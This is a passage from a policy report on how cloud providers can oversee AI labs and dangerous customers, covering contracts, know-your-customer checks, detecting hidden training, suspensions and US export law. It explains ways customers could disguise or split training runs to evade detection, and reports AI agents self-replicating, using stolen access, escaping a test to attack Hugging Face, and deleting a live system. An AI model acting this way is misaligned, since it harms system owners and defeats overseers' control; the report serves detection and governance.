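Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Infobae, Anthropic's prospectus describes all three as its investors, competitors and customers. Their contracts generally can't be canceled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. These limits on cancellation protect Anthropic from a sudden withdrawal much better than the SpaceX lease does. They also make it harder for a provider to leave because of a safety concern, unless the contract treats a containment failure as a serious breach. A clause that does this should still give the lab time to fix the problem while its tests are paused.

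A provider's interests can conflict. As a competitor, it could gain from interrupting a rival's work or learning about an unreleased model. As an investor and supplier, it loses money if the lab has to stop. SpaceX got 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, from one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. A company with that much revenue at stake seems more likely to ignore a warning than to invent one, although Musk's comments show that both are possible. In November he said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen.

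The agreement can reduce both problems. The provider's security staff, not its AI business or sales team, should receive the test schedule and decide about disconnections. They should use telemetry from the test only for security and billing, and explain each disconnection in writing. They should also record each warning they decide not to act on, since a provider that wants to keep a large customer is more likely to fail by doing nothing.

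Amazon, Google, Microsoft and xAI have published frontier safety policies, but these cover the companies' own models, not their customers'. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies and describes them as protocols for how companies will evaluate their own models and limit the risks. Amazon, for example, promises safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a danger threshold, and xAI's framework concerns the safety of "its AI models". A lab that rents machines from Amazon is bound by its contract with Amazon, including the acceptable-use rules, but doesn't thereby agree to Amazon's thresholds.

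Extending the policies to customers would have some appeal. If a provider believes its own model needs strict containment at a certain level of ability, a customer's model with the same ability is no safer because it runs on rented hardware. But the provider would then be writing safety rules for its competitors and would need to know what their models can do, and labs have good reason to withhold that information from it.

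It would be better for the lab to promise the provider that it will follow its own published safety policy, and for an independent inspector to confirm this once a year. The promise should name a version of the policy. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 to version 3.4 in little more than a year and dropped some commitments, so a promise to follow "the current policy" could become weaker without anyone changing the contract. If the lab rewrites its policy, it should have to tell the provider and keep following the old version on the provider's machines until both agree to the new one.

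## How a provider can recognise and limit a dangerous customer

A lab that promises to follow a published safety policy has told its provider who it is and roughly what it plans to do. Other customers may hide both. They could rent chips to train a dangerous model, run a stolen one, or remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. An AI agent could also rent machines for itself. None of these customers would send the provider a test schedule, so the provider's staff would have to rely on paperwork and telemetry.

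### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper records who used which machines, so that investigators can trace an incident to a person or company. A verifier checks who a customer is and whether the work matches what the customer declared. An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

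Providers already collect telemetry that covers most of the record keeping. Verification takes more effort, since somebody has to analyse the records and decide what looks wrong. Heim and colleagues rightly separate verification from enforcement, because a police warning may oblige a provider to cut off a customer it hasn't investigated, and a provider may find a violation that a regulator should handle.

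Security matters here because a dangerous customer may be running a model stolen from a careful customer. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and customer could keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed expert groups.

The model for these measures is banking, where firms identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. The comparison is imperfect because a bank sees the amount and recipient of every payment, while a cloud provider sees how much computing a customer does but not what the customer is computing.

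### What an identity check would collect

Banks run "know your customer" (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who ultimately benefits from the service. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out AI chips. The scheme would cover only customers renting enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly.

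| What the provider collects | Purpose | Cost to the customer's privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, proof of incorporation, address, tax number, directors and board | Confirm that the company exists and who runs it | Low; much of this is already in public registers |
| Birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and owners | Find the people behind a shell company | High; a thief could use this information |
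| Purpose of the work, and anyone the customer sublets to | Compare the plan with the actual use | Moderate; a provider with its own AI business learns a rival's plans |
| Chip-hours and general patterns of use | Notice a customer nearing the threshold or departing from the plan | Low; the provider already has most of this |
| Information shared with other providers | Find customers who spread their work around | Moderate; competitors may learn who is buying |

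Here an owner is anyone who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The provider wouldn't need to see the customer's code or data.

The provider would report "high-risk" customers to the government. Warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having an unclear source of funds, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. Egan and Heim also list having directors who are currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern. This last sign would catch many ordinary scientists, so it's a better reason to ask questions than to refuse service.

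Customers don't always know how much compute they will use, so Egan and Heim suggest warning them at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use either far less or far more, and orders of that size usually go through a sales team.

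The history of banking suggests that rules alone won't be enough. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators didn't enforce the requirement to report large cash transactions from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### A large training run on the bill

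A widely discussed threshold for AI training is 10²⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. It comes from a US executive order of 2023 that the government has since withdrawn. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job, or roughly 40 percent of its theoretical peak. The run therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

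The run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the run would cost between $174 million and $278 million.

| Size of run | Chip-hours on H100s | One way to do it | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 100,000 chips for 29 days | $174 million to $278 million |
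| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days | $1.7 million to $2.8 million |
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | 100 chips for 29 days | $174,000 to $278,000 |

The estimate depends on how efficiently the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues estimated 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours, which implies roughly half the useful speed per chip. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the provider has to convert each type separately. But any provider would notice an order this large under either estimate.

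A run a thousand times smaller is much harder to notice. A start-up or a university group might rent 100 chips for a month, and a provider can't investigate every customer of that size. The bill also gives only an upper limit on the computing the customer did, and doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, twenty or none. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, so a customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP in total may not have trained any model with more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

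A fixed compute threshold also catches less over time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, or some 2.6 million chip-hours. Removing the safeguards from a downloadable model takes far less computing than training one, so a customer who only does that will never come near the threshold.

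### Telling training from serving

A provider that knows how much computing a customer uses can also try to work out what kind of computing it is. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare their plans and checking the declarations against telemetry, which is easier than identifying an unknown job from telemetry alone.

A provider can start with billing data. Renting tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network suggests that the customer is training a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange results constantly. If so, the network data should show heavy, regular traffic between the machines and little traffic with the outside world. A customer serving a model to the public will instead have a steady flow of requests coming in and answers going out.

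Training and serving also differ in their power use. Training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while serving's power use varies with demand. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity to spare, because the chips all reached peak power at the same time, while serving left about 21 percent.

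*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well such signals work when a customer tries to hide training. The researchers used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to recognise training. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. They then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them.

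The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that used several chips, even when it had never seen that disguise. It caught only 43 to 87 percent when the disguises were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The hardest to catch was a disguised form of LoRA, a method that uses little compute to adjust a small part of an existing model. This is worrying because LoRA is also a convenient way to remove a model's safeguards.

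Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips at a time and assumed that nobody could falsify the readings. That assumption is reasonable if the provider controls the software that collects the readings, but on a bare-metal machine the customer controls that software.

A provider can avoid that problem by measuring electricity outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe that took ten million readings a second to separate training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models their classifier hadn't seen. But fitting and maintaining a probe for every chip in a large data centre would be a lot of work.

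*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training that needs only one power meter for a whole facility, taking at least two readings a second. Training alternates between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second and leaves a faint rhythm in the facility's power use. The method tracks the rhythm as it drifts, which happens when a chip overheats or a connection slows down.

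In simulations, the method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of eight disguises, only varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously defeated it. With a full day of data, the method still found at least 87 percent of the runs hidden this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, a customer using this disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. If the same held for a run of 70 million chip-hours, the disguised run would take between 135 million and 257 million chip-hours.

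These results are promising but come from a simulation in which one job used 90 percent of the facility's peak computing power. A provider with hundreds of customers in one building would need to meter each customer's racks separately. Other work with a similar pattern would also set off the alarm.

False alarms would be a problem for any of these methods. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time, so a single check of 10,000 customers who weren't training anything would wrongly flag about 300. Most training is also legal and harmless, so the classification is useful mainly when it contradicts what the customer declared.

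Reinforcement learning may blur the difference further, because a model attempting tasks uses the chips in much the same way as one serving customers. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could probably recognise both initial training and serving at large scale, but they didn't extend that judgement to later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

### Customers who split a run

Seferis and Fist describe three ways a customer could split a large run into smaller jobs to try to stay under a threshold. The customer can run the jobs one after another, each continuing from the half-trained model the last one produced. It can run them at the same time under several accounts, with the jobs exchanging updates. Or it can disguise the jobs as something else, such as weather simulations.

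Their proposed defence has two stages:

1. The provider measures each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. The limit for total operations could be 10²⁴, a hundredth of the reporting threshold, so that the parts of a split run still show up.
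2. The provider adds up each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran together and exchanged a lot of data. If the total passes the reporting threshold, or the combined speed passes a limit of its own, somebody inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a customer staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a leading model, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a three-year limit equals about 2,600 H100s running continuously. Adding fake activity to disguise a job doesn't help the customer, because it can only raise the measurements.

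Seferis and Fist argue for the method but didn't test it on real or simulated customer records, so they can't say how many innocent customers it would flag. They consider unnecessary inspections acceptable because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

The method also relies on providers reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers could host the largest training runs. But a customer who splits a run no longer needs one of those providers. A job just under 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s for a month, which a smaller GPU cloud might well be able to supply. The method would have to include those companies too, and all of them would have to recognise when two accounts belong to the same customer, which a well-made shell company could hide.

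Seferis and Fist acknowledge that detection could fail if training needs almost no communication between its parts, for example if somebody trains several sections of a model separately and joins them at the end. They cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, though with small models and only four servers of eight chips each. They argue that training a leading model would still produce enough regular traffic to notice, even after a thousandfold cut. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so a provider shouldn't count on low-communication training remaining limited to small models.

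### Harmful services and agents that rent machines

Once a model is running, the provider can estimate how many copies are active or how fast they are working, and can see whether they exchange data with the outside world. It can't tell from this whether the customer is running a tutoring service or a fraud. Somebody outside usually has to complain first. The provider can then use its records to find the account and check when the account's machines ran and what they connected to.

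An agent that rents machines for itself would be even harder to identify. In 2023, METR tested whether a model could copy itself onto a rented server. In a 2024 analysis, METR staff described how models that could do this outside anyone's control might earn money, obtain computing power and multiply. They saw no barrier that would clearly stop such agents, but disagreed about how important the threat was.

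Some later work is more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, concludes that shutting down servers would stop working once an AI could reliably replicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the narrower point that nobody has the authority to shut down every copy across many organisations. The narrower point is more convincing, because every copy needs a machine that somebody owns, and switching off that machine stops the copy. The hard part is finding all the copies, because each provider sees only its own customers.

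Copies in data centres would at least be easier to stop than copies on home computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological obstacle to controls at the level of a data centre, such as switches that turn off its chips. Of the controls they assessed, they rated those built into chips, in software, and on consumer hardware as the least ready.

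The provider still has to notice the agent, and the size of the bill won't help much. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that a capable downloadable model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, runs on two H100s. Renting those would cost about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. A trillion-parameter model that needs 13 chips would cost $23,000 to $37,000 a month, which is still an ordinary expense for a start-up.

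Egan and Heim wanted checks to confirm that every large customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly to keep rogue AI systems from obtaining computing power. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, designed for large training runs, would miss small rentals, since two H100s would take almost 4,000 years to reach it. Catching rogue AI systems would therefore require at least a light identity check for anyone who rents an AI chip.

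It's no longer suspicious for an agent to open an account. Cloudflare (2026), which runs websites and software for its customers, announced in April that agents can create accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, buy web addresses and put applications online. A person must accept the terms of service, and the payments company Stripe vouches for that person's identity. By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, which at the prices above would pay for 12 to 20 hours on two H100s.

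This arrangement is sensible because it connects the account to a person without requiring the provider to work out whether a human or an agent is typing. It would fail if the agent had stolen somebody's Stripe login. Users can also raise the spending limit, but a low limit for new accounts still gives the real owner time to notice the theft.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used published research and 14 expert interviews to look for other signs that an AI is operating outside human control. They rated signs of an AI copying itself across cloud systems as highly valuable but hard for outsiders to detect. They thought legal access to providers' records would make detection much more feasible. Activity around the clock is a weak sign because ordinary software also runs at night.

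They were most confident about watching traffic to the companies that host advanced models. An agent that depends on a hosted model has to keep contacting it, and the cloud provider can see the address even if it can't read the messages. An agent that runs its own copy of a model on the rented machine makes no such calls, so the provider would have to rely on cruder signals, such as the forbidden traffic that exposed ROME at Alibaba Cloud, or several new accounts sharing the same payment details.

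Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real case on which to test their methods. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents were running code on other organisations' machines, using access they had stolen rather than accounts they had opened.

An agent working inside a legitimate account is the hardest to recognise. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which an AWS coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent was doing its assigned job, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

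### From a question to a suspension

Since most of these signals are ambiguous, a provider needs responses it can apply in steps. Heim and colleagues mention several that are less severe than closing an account, including asking the customer for an explanation, reducing the customer's capacity and stopping a single job.

| Response | When it makes sense | What the provider does | Cost of a mistake |
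|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The use doesn't match the declaration | Asks a named person at the customer to explain | A little staff time |
| Quota | The customer gives no good answer, or nears a threshold without having completed its checks | Blocks new machines and leaves existing ones running | The customer can't expand for a few days |
| Suspension | Machines are attacking outsiders, or the customer's identity is false | Cuts the network connection and keeps the disks | The customer's service goes down |
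| Report | The evidence points to a serious crime or danger, or the law requires it | Gives the authorities the customer's identity and usage records | An innocent customer faces an investigation |

The order of these steps isn't fixed. An attack in progress justifies immediate suspension, and the police may ask a provider to leave an account open while they investigate. The provider's query to a customer also has to reach a human. If an AI agent opened the account, it may control the account's email address and can probably write a convincing reply, so the provider should call the company on a number from a public register.

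One of the best-known suspensions by a cloud provider shows how quickly a provider can act and what happens afterwards, although it did not involve a dangerous AI model. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account late the next day. AWS said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence to Parler over several weeks, and that Parler had no effective way to remove such material. AWS offered to preserve Parler's data so the company could move it. Parler sued, but a judge declined to order AWS to restore the service. The site was back online with another host in mid-February, about five weeks after it went down.

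AWS could read the evidence because the posts were public. Microsoft had a harder case in August 2025, when the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said its review relied on its own business records, not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the report, including details of the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions, but it left other services to the Israeli military running.

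Microsoft's case is the more useful precedent for AI. Microsoft confirmed a serious allegation without opening the customer's files, and it withdrew particular services instead of closing every account. But it acted only after journalists had told it where to look. A review it had published in May found no evidence that its technology was being used to harm people in Gaza. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first story, so the suspension may have come too late to affect that data.

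### Mistakes, and customers who leave

Wrongly suspending a run on 100,000 chips wastes $6 million to $9.6 million of computing time a day, at $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour. A small customer may lose less money but have nobody at the provider to call. If a classifier wrongly flags 300 customers, the provider should question them rather than suspend their accounts. It should suspend a customer only when it has evidence of harm or deception, and somebody who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal.

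Even a justified suspension may not stop a dangerous customer for long. A customer who has kept a copy of a half-trained model can continue training it on another provider's machines. Copying even a trillion-parameter model takes minutes over a fast connection. Finding another 100,000 chips could take months, but finding another 100 might take an afternoon. Suspension therefore works best against very large training runs and worst against small services and agents.

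Providers could warn each other about customers they have suspended. Egan and Heim point out that US competition law may restrict this, although the authorities have said that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause problems. Providers could also use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. However, a mistaken warning could cause an innocent customer to lose access everywhere at once, so each warning should state the evidence, expire after a fixed period and give the customer a way to challenge it.

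Egan and Heim warned that if the US acted alone, it could push customers who value privacy towards countries with looser rules. They still preferred supervising cloud access to banning it, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but can't take back a chip it has sold.

None of these measures works well when the customer and the provider are the same company. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Anthropic is building some of its own. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal use, so that a company can't avoid them by claiming it has no customer. But the company's data-centre staff would then have to investigate their colleagues and perhaps suspend its most important project.

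The company can still secure its machines and keep records, but someone outside it would have to do the verifying. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for that situation. An inspector would still need permission to enter the building, but could then attach a power meter to the facility's supply cable and compare its readings with the company's declared work, without having to trust the company's software or staff. Barnett and colleagues also rate regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as technologically ready.

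## What the law requires of providers

Most laws that bind cloud providers concern their customers' identities or the security of their own systems. None of the main US, EU or British laws requires a provider to find out whether a customer's AI model is dangerous, although lawmakers have come close to requiring this. Since November 2026, US export rules have also put pressure on data centres outside the United States to check who is really using their chips.

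The US Stored Communications Act normally stops providers from giving customers' data to the government without legal process. It allows them to do so, but doesn't require it, when they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

### The 2024 proposal and California's veto

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required AI companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. It also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers with foreign customers. Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, and its Bureau of Industry and Security took comments until 29 April (BIS, 2024). The text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

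US providers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity before opening an account. They would also have had to collect payment details and the internet addresses the customer connected from, identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resold their services would have had to do the same.

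The proposal would also have required providers to report within 15 days if they knew that a foreign customer might train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the expected amount of computing, the dates, the type of chip and how the customer protected its model weights. An investment made in cloud credits could also have triggered a report, which matters because hyperscalers invest in labs. The maximum civil penalty was at least twice the value of the transaction, or $348 million for a training run that cost $174 million to rent.

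A dangerous-capability test would not have triggered a report, because testing a model isn't training it. American customers were outside the proposal altogether.

Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's entry, which relies on a March 2025 copy of the text, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The reports on training runs came from the revoked order, but the identity checks also rest on an order from January 2021, so Commerce could revive them without a new one.

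California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers as well. Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to anyone operating a computing cluster that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵, so this means roughly 100,000 of them, or half as many if the count uses the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. When a customer rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to:

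- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for;
- assess whether it intended to train such a model;
- keep the records for seven years;
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, since a stolen trillion-parameter model can run on about 13 chips. It is a weaker argument against the shutdown duty, because providers can already cut off a customer. California's next law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, put duties on labs but dropped the vetoed bill's duties on cluster operators.

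### The export rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, and data centres in the region sold computing power to China.

BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule came into force on 19 November 2026 and comments close on 19 January 2027.

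The rule works mainly through the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from listed places. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists them as Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

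Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to these companies without reaching the threshold. With newer Nvidia chips, the limit falls to 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to the National Law Review's calculations.

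At $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $1.4 million to $2.2 million a month. They could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days but would need more than ten years for 10²⁶, so the rule is much stricter than SB 1047 for the companies it covers. But 757 chips could run 58 copies of a trillion-parameter model, so the rule wouldn't stop a company from a listed country from running a stolen one.

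| Who rents what | TPP that counts | Does the new control require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 700 H100s in Japan | 11.1 million | No, but an older control may if this is most of the data centre |
| A Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Japan and 400 in Malaysia, at linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| A Singaporean start-up rents 800 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese company | 12.7 million | Yes |
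| A Chinese retailer rents 800 H100s in Japan only to recommend products | 12.7 million | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
| A Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia | None | No, because the chips never left the United States |
| A Canadian company with no ties to a listed country rents 100,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for cyberattacks | None | No |

The second row is over the threshold because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites connected to work as a single pool, and that a digital link is enough. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one customer's work between two linked buildings.

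### Checking the customer's customer

As the third row shows, a chip supplier has to learn about the data centre's customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It also has to consider whether a customer from an unlisted country is training models for, or supplying them to, a company from a listed country. Suppliers will therefore want to see the data centre's KYC records.

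Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The data centre therefore has a strong reason to collect the information, since it may be unable to buy chips without it.

The rule can also apply to a provider that already has its chips. If the provider starts renting more than the permitted amount to companies from listed countries, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators are not exempt. The rule therefore covers an AWS or Microsoft data centre in Europe.

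Providers that were already over the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. That is only 29 days after comments close. BIS decides applications case by case, so providers also have to plan for a refusal. Katten recommends that contracts give the provider the right to audit and suspend customers. The same clauses would help a provider deal with a dangerous customer from any country.

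The exception for recommendation systems is not certain. Katten notes that the rule exempts operators serving such systems, but its introduction says they need a licence after 90 days.

An older export control can apply even below the new threshold. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company from a listed country. BIS now says that this always included cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a Chinese company uses 60 of a small data centre's 100 H100s, it falls below the new threshold, but the supplier may have broken the older rule years ago. BIS wants companies in that position to report themselves.

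Another rule, published in January, puts a similar duty on some buyers in China (Federal Register, 2026). It allows licences for certain chips if the buyer has "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

### A rule about customers, not dangerous models

Whether the November rule applies doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Japan to forecast the weather is subject to it, while the Canadian company in the last row of the table is not. The rule also has no exemption for safety evaluations. It would apply to a Chinese lab testing its model's containment on those 800 chips just as it would if the lab were training a new model. A British evaluator with no ties to a listed country wouldn't need a licence, however risky its test was.

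This is a limitation for AI safety, but BIS wrote the rule to keep computing power from particular countries. The limitation also makes the rule easier to apply, because a provider can usually establish who owns a customer, whereas judging a model's danger may require access to the customer's code and tests.

The rule may still help safety indirectly. Foreign data centres that sell to many customers will have to build better identity checks and record how many chips each group of customers uses. They could use these records to trace an escaped model. But the rule gives no new reason to do this to data centres in the United States, which are among the places labs are most likely to test their models.

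BIS also used the rule to remove an earlier control on exporting certain model weights. That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

### Doubts about legal authority

BIS had long advised companies that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access. WilmerHale concludes that it's unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule without that bill. The firm also sees signs of a dispute within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

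The licence requirement for new shipments probably has the firmest legal basis, because BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. The claim that a chip has been "transferred" when a different customer logs in looks weaker, since the chip hasn't moved and its owner hasn't changed. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". A court could uphold the controls on shipments and reject the rest.

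The rule has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it an important step in closing loopholes China had exploited for years, in a statement the committee published as *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Until a court rules otherwise, providers should treat the whole rule as binding.

### Bills before Congress

The bill that BIS supported, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It still wasn't law on 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

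The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. Freshfields explains that remote access covers a foreign person using a network to reach a controlled item from another location. This definition doesn't require the item to be abroad, so BIS could apparently use it to regulate Chinese customers' use of data centres in Virginia, which the November rule doesn't cover. The bill itself wouldn't impose specific duties on providers, so BIS would have to write them and could decide whether to exempt evaluations.

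IAPS, a think tank that supports giving BIS this power, finds problems with both versions of the bill in its analysis *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Senate version covers customers who train a model on rented bare machines but not those who train the same model on a managed platform. The House version could extend to software services, which might let BIS control who uses American AI models. A foreign third-party evaluator could then need a licence for black-box access to a hosted model.

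The AI Kill Switch Act, which is more directly about safety, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

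The bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the operator to limit or shut down the system. An operator that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the operator would carry out the order itself and have to preserve the model's weights and records.

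A provider that only rents out machines doesn't seem to be covered. One that sells access to a lab's model through its own service might be, depending on which company counts as the operator. Either way, a lab using rented machines might need its provider's help to comply, and would have to include that help in its contract.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that outsiders can use. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Exempting a model that misbehaves inside its sandbox makes sense, because evaluators are trying to find such behaviour, but the exemption should end when the model reaches somebody else's computer.

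Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would apply to the leading labs, not their cloud providers. But a government that blocked a training run on rented machines would probably want the provider to confirm that the run had stopped.

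### Europe, Britain and China

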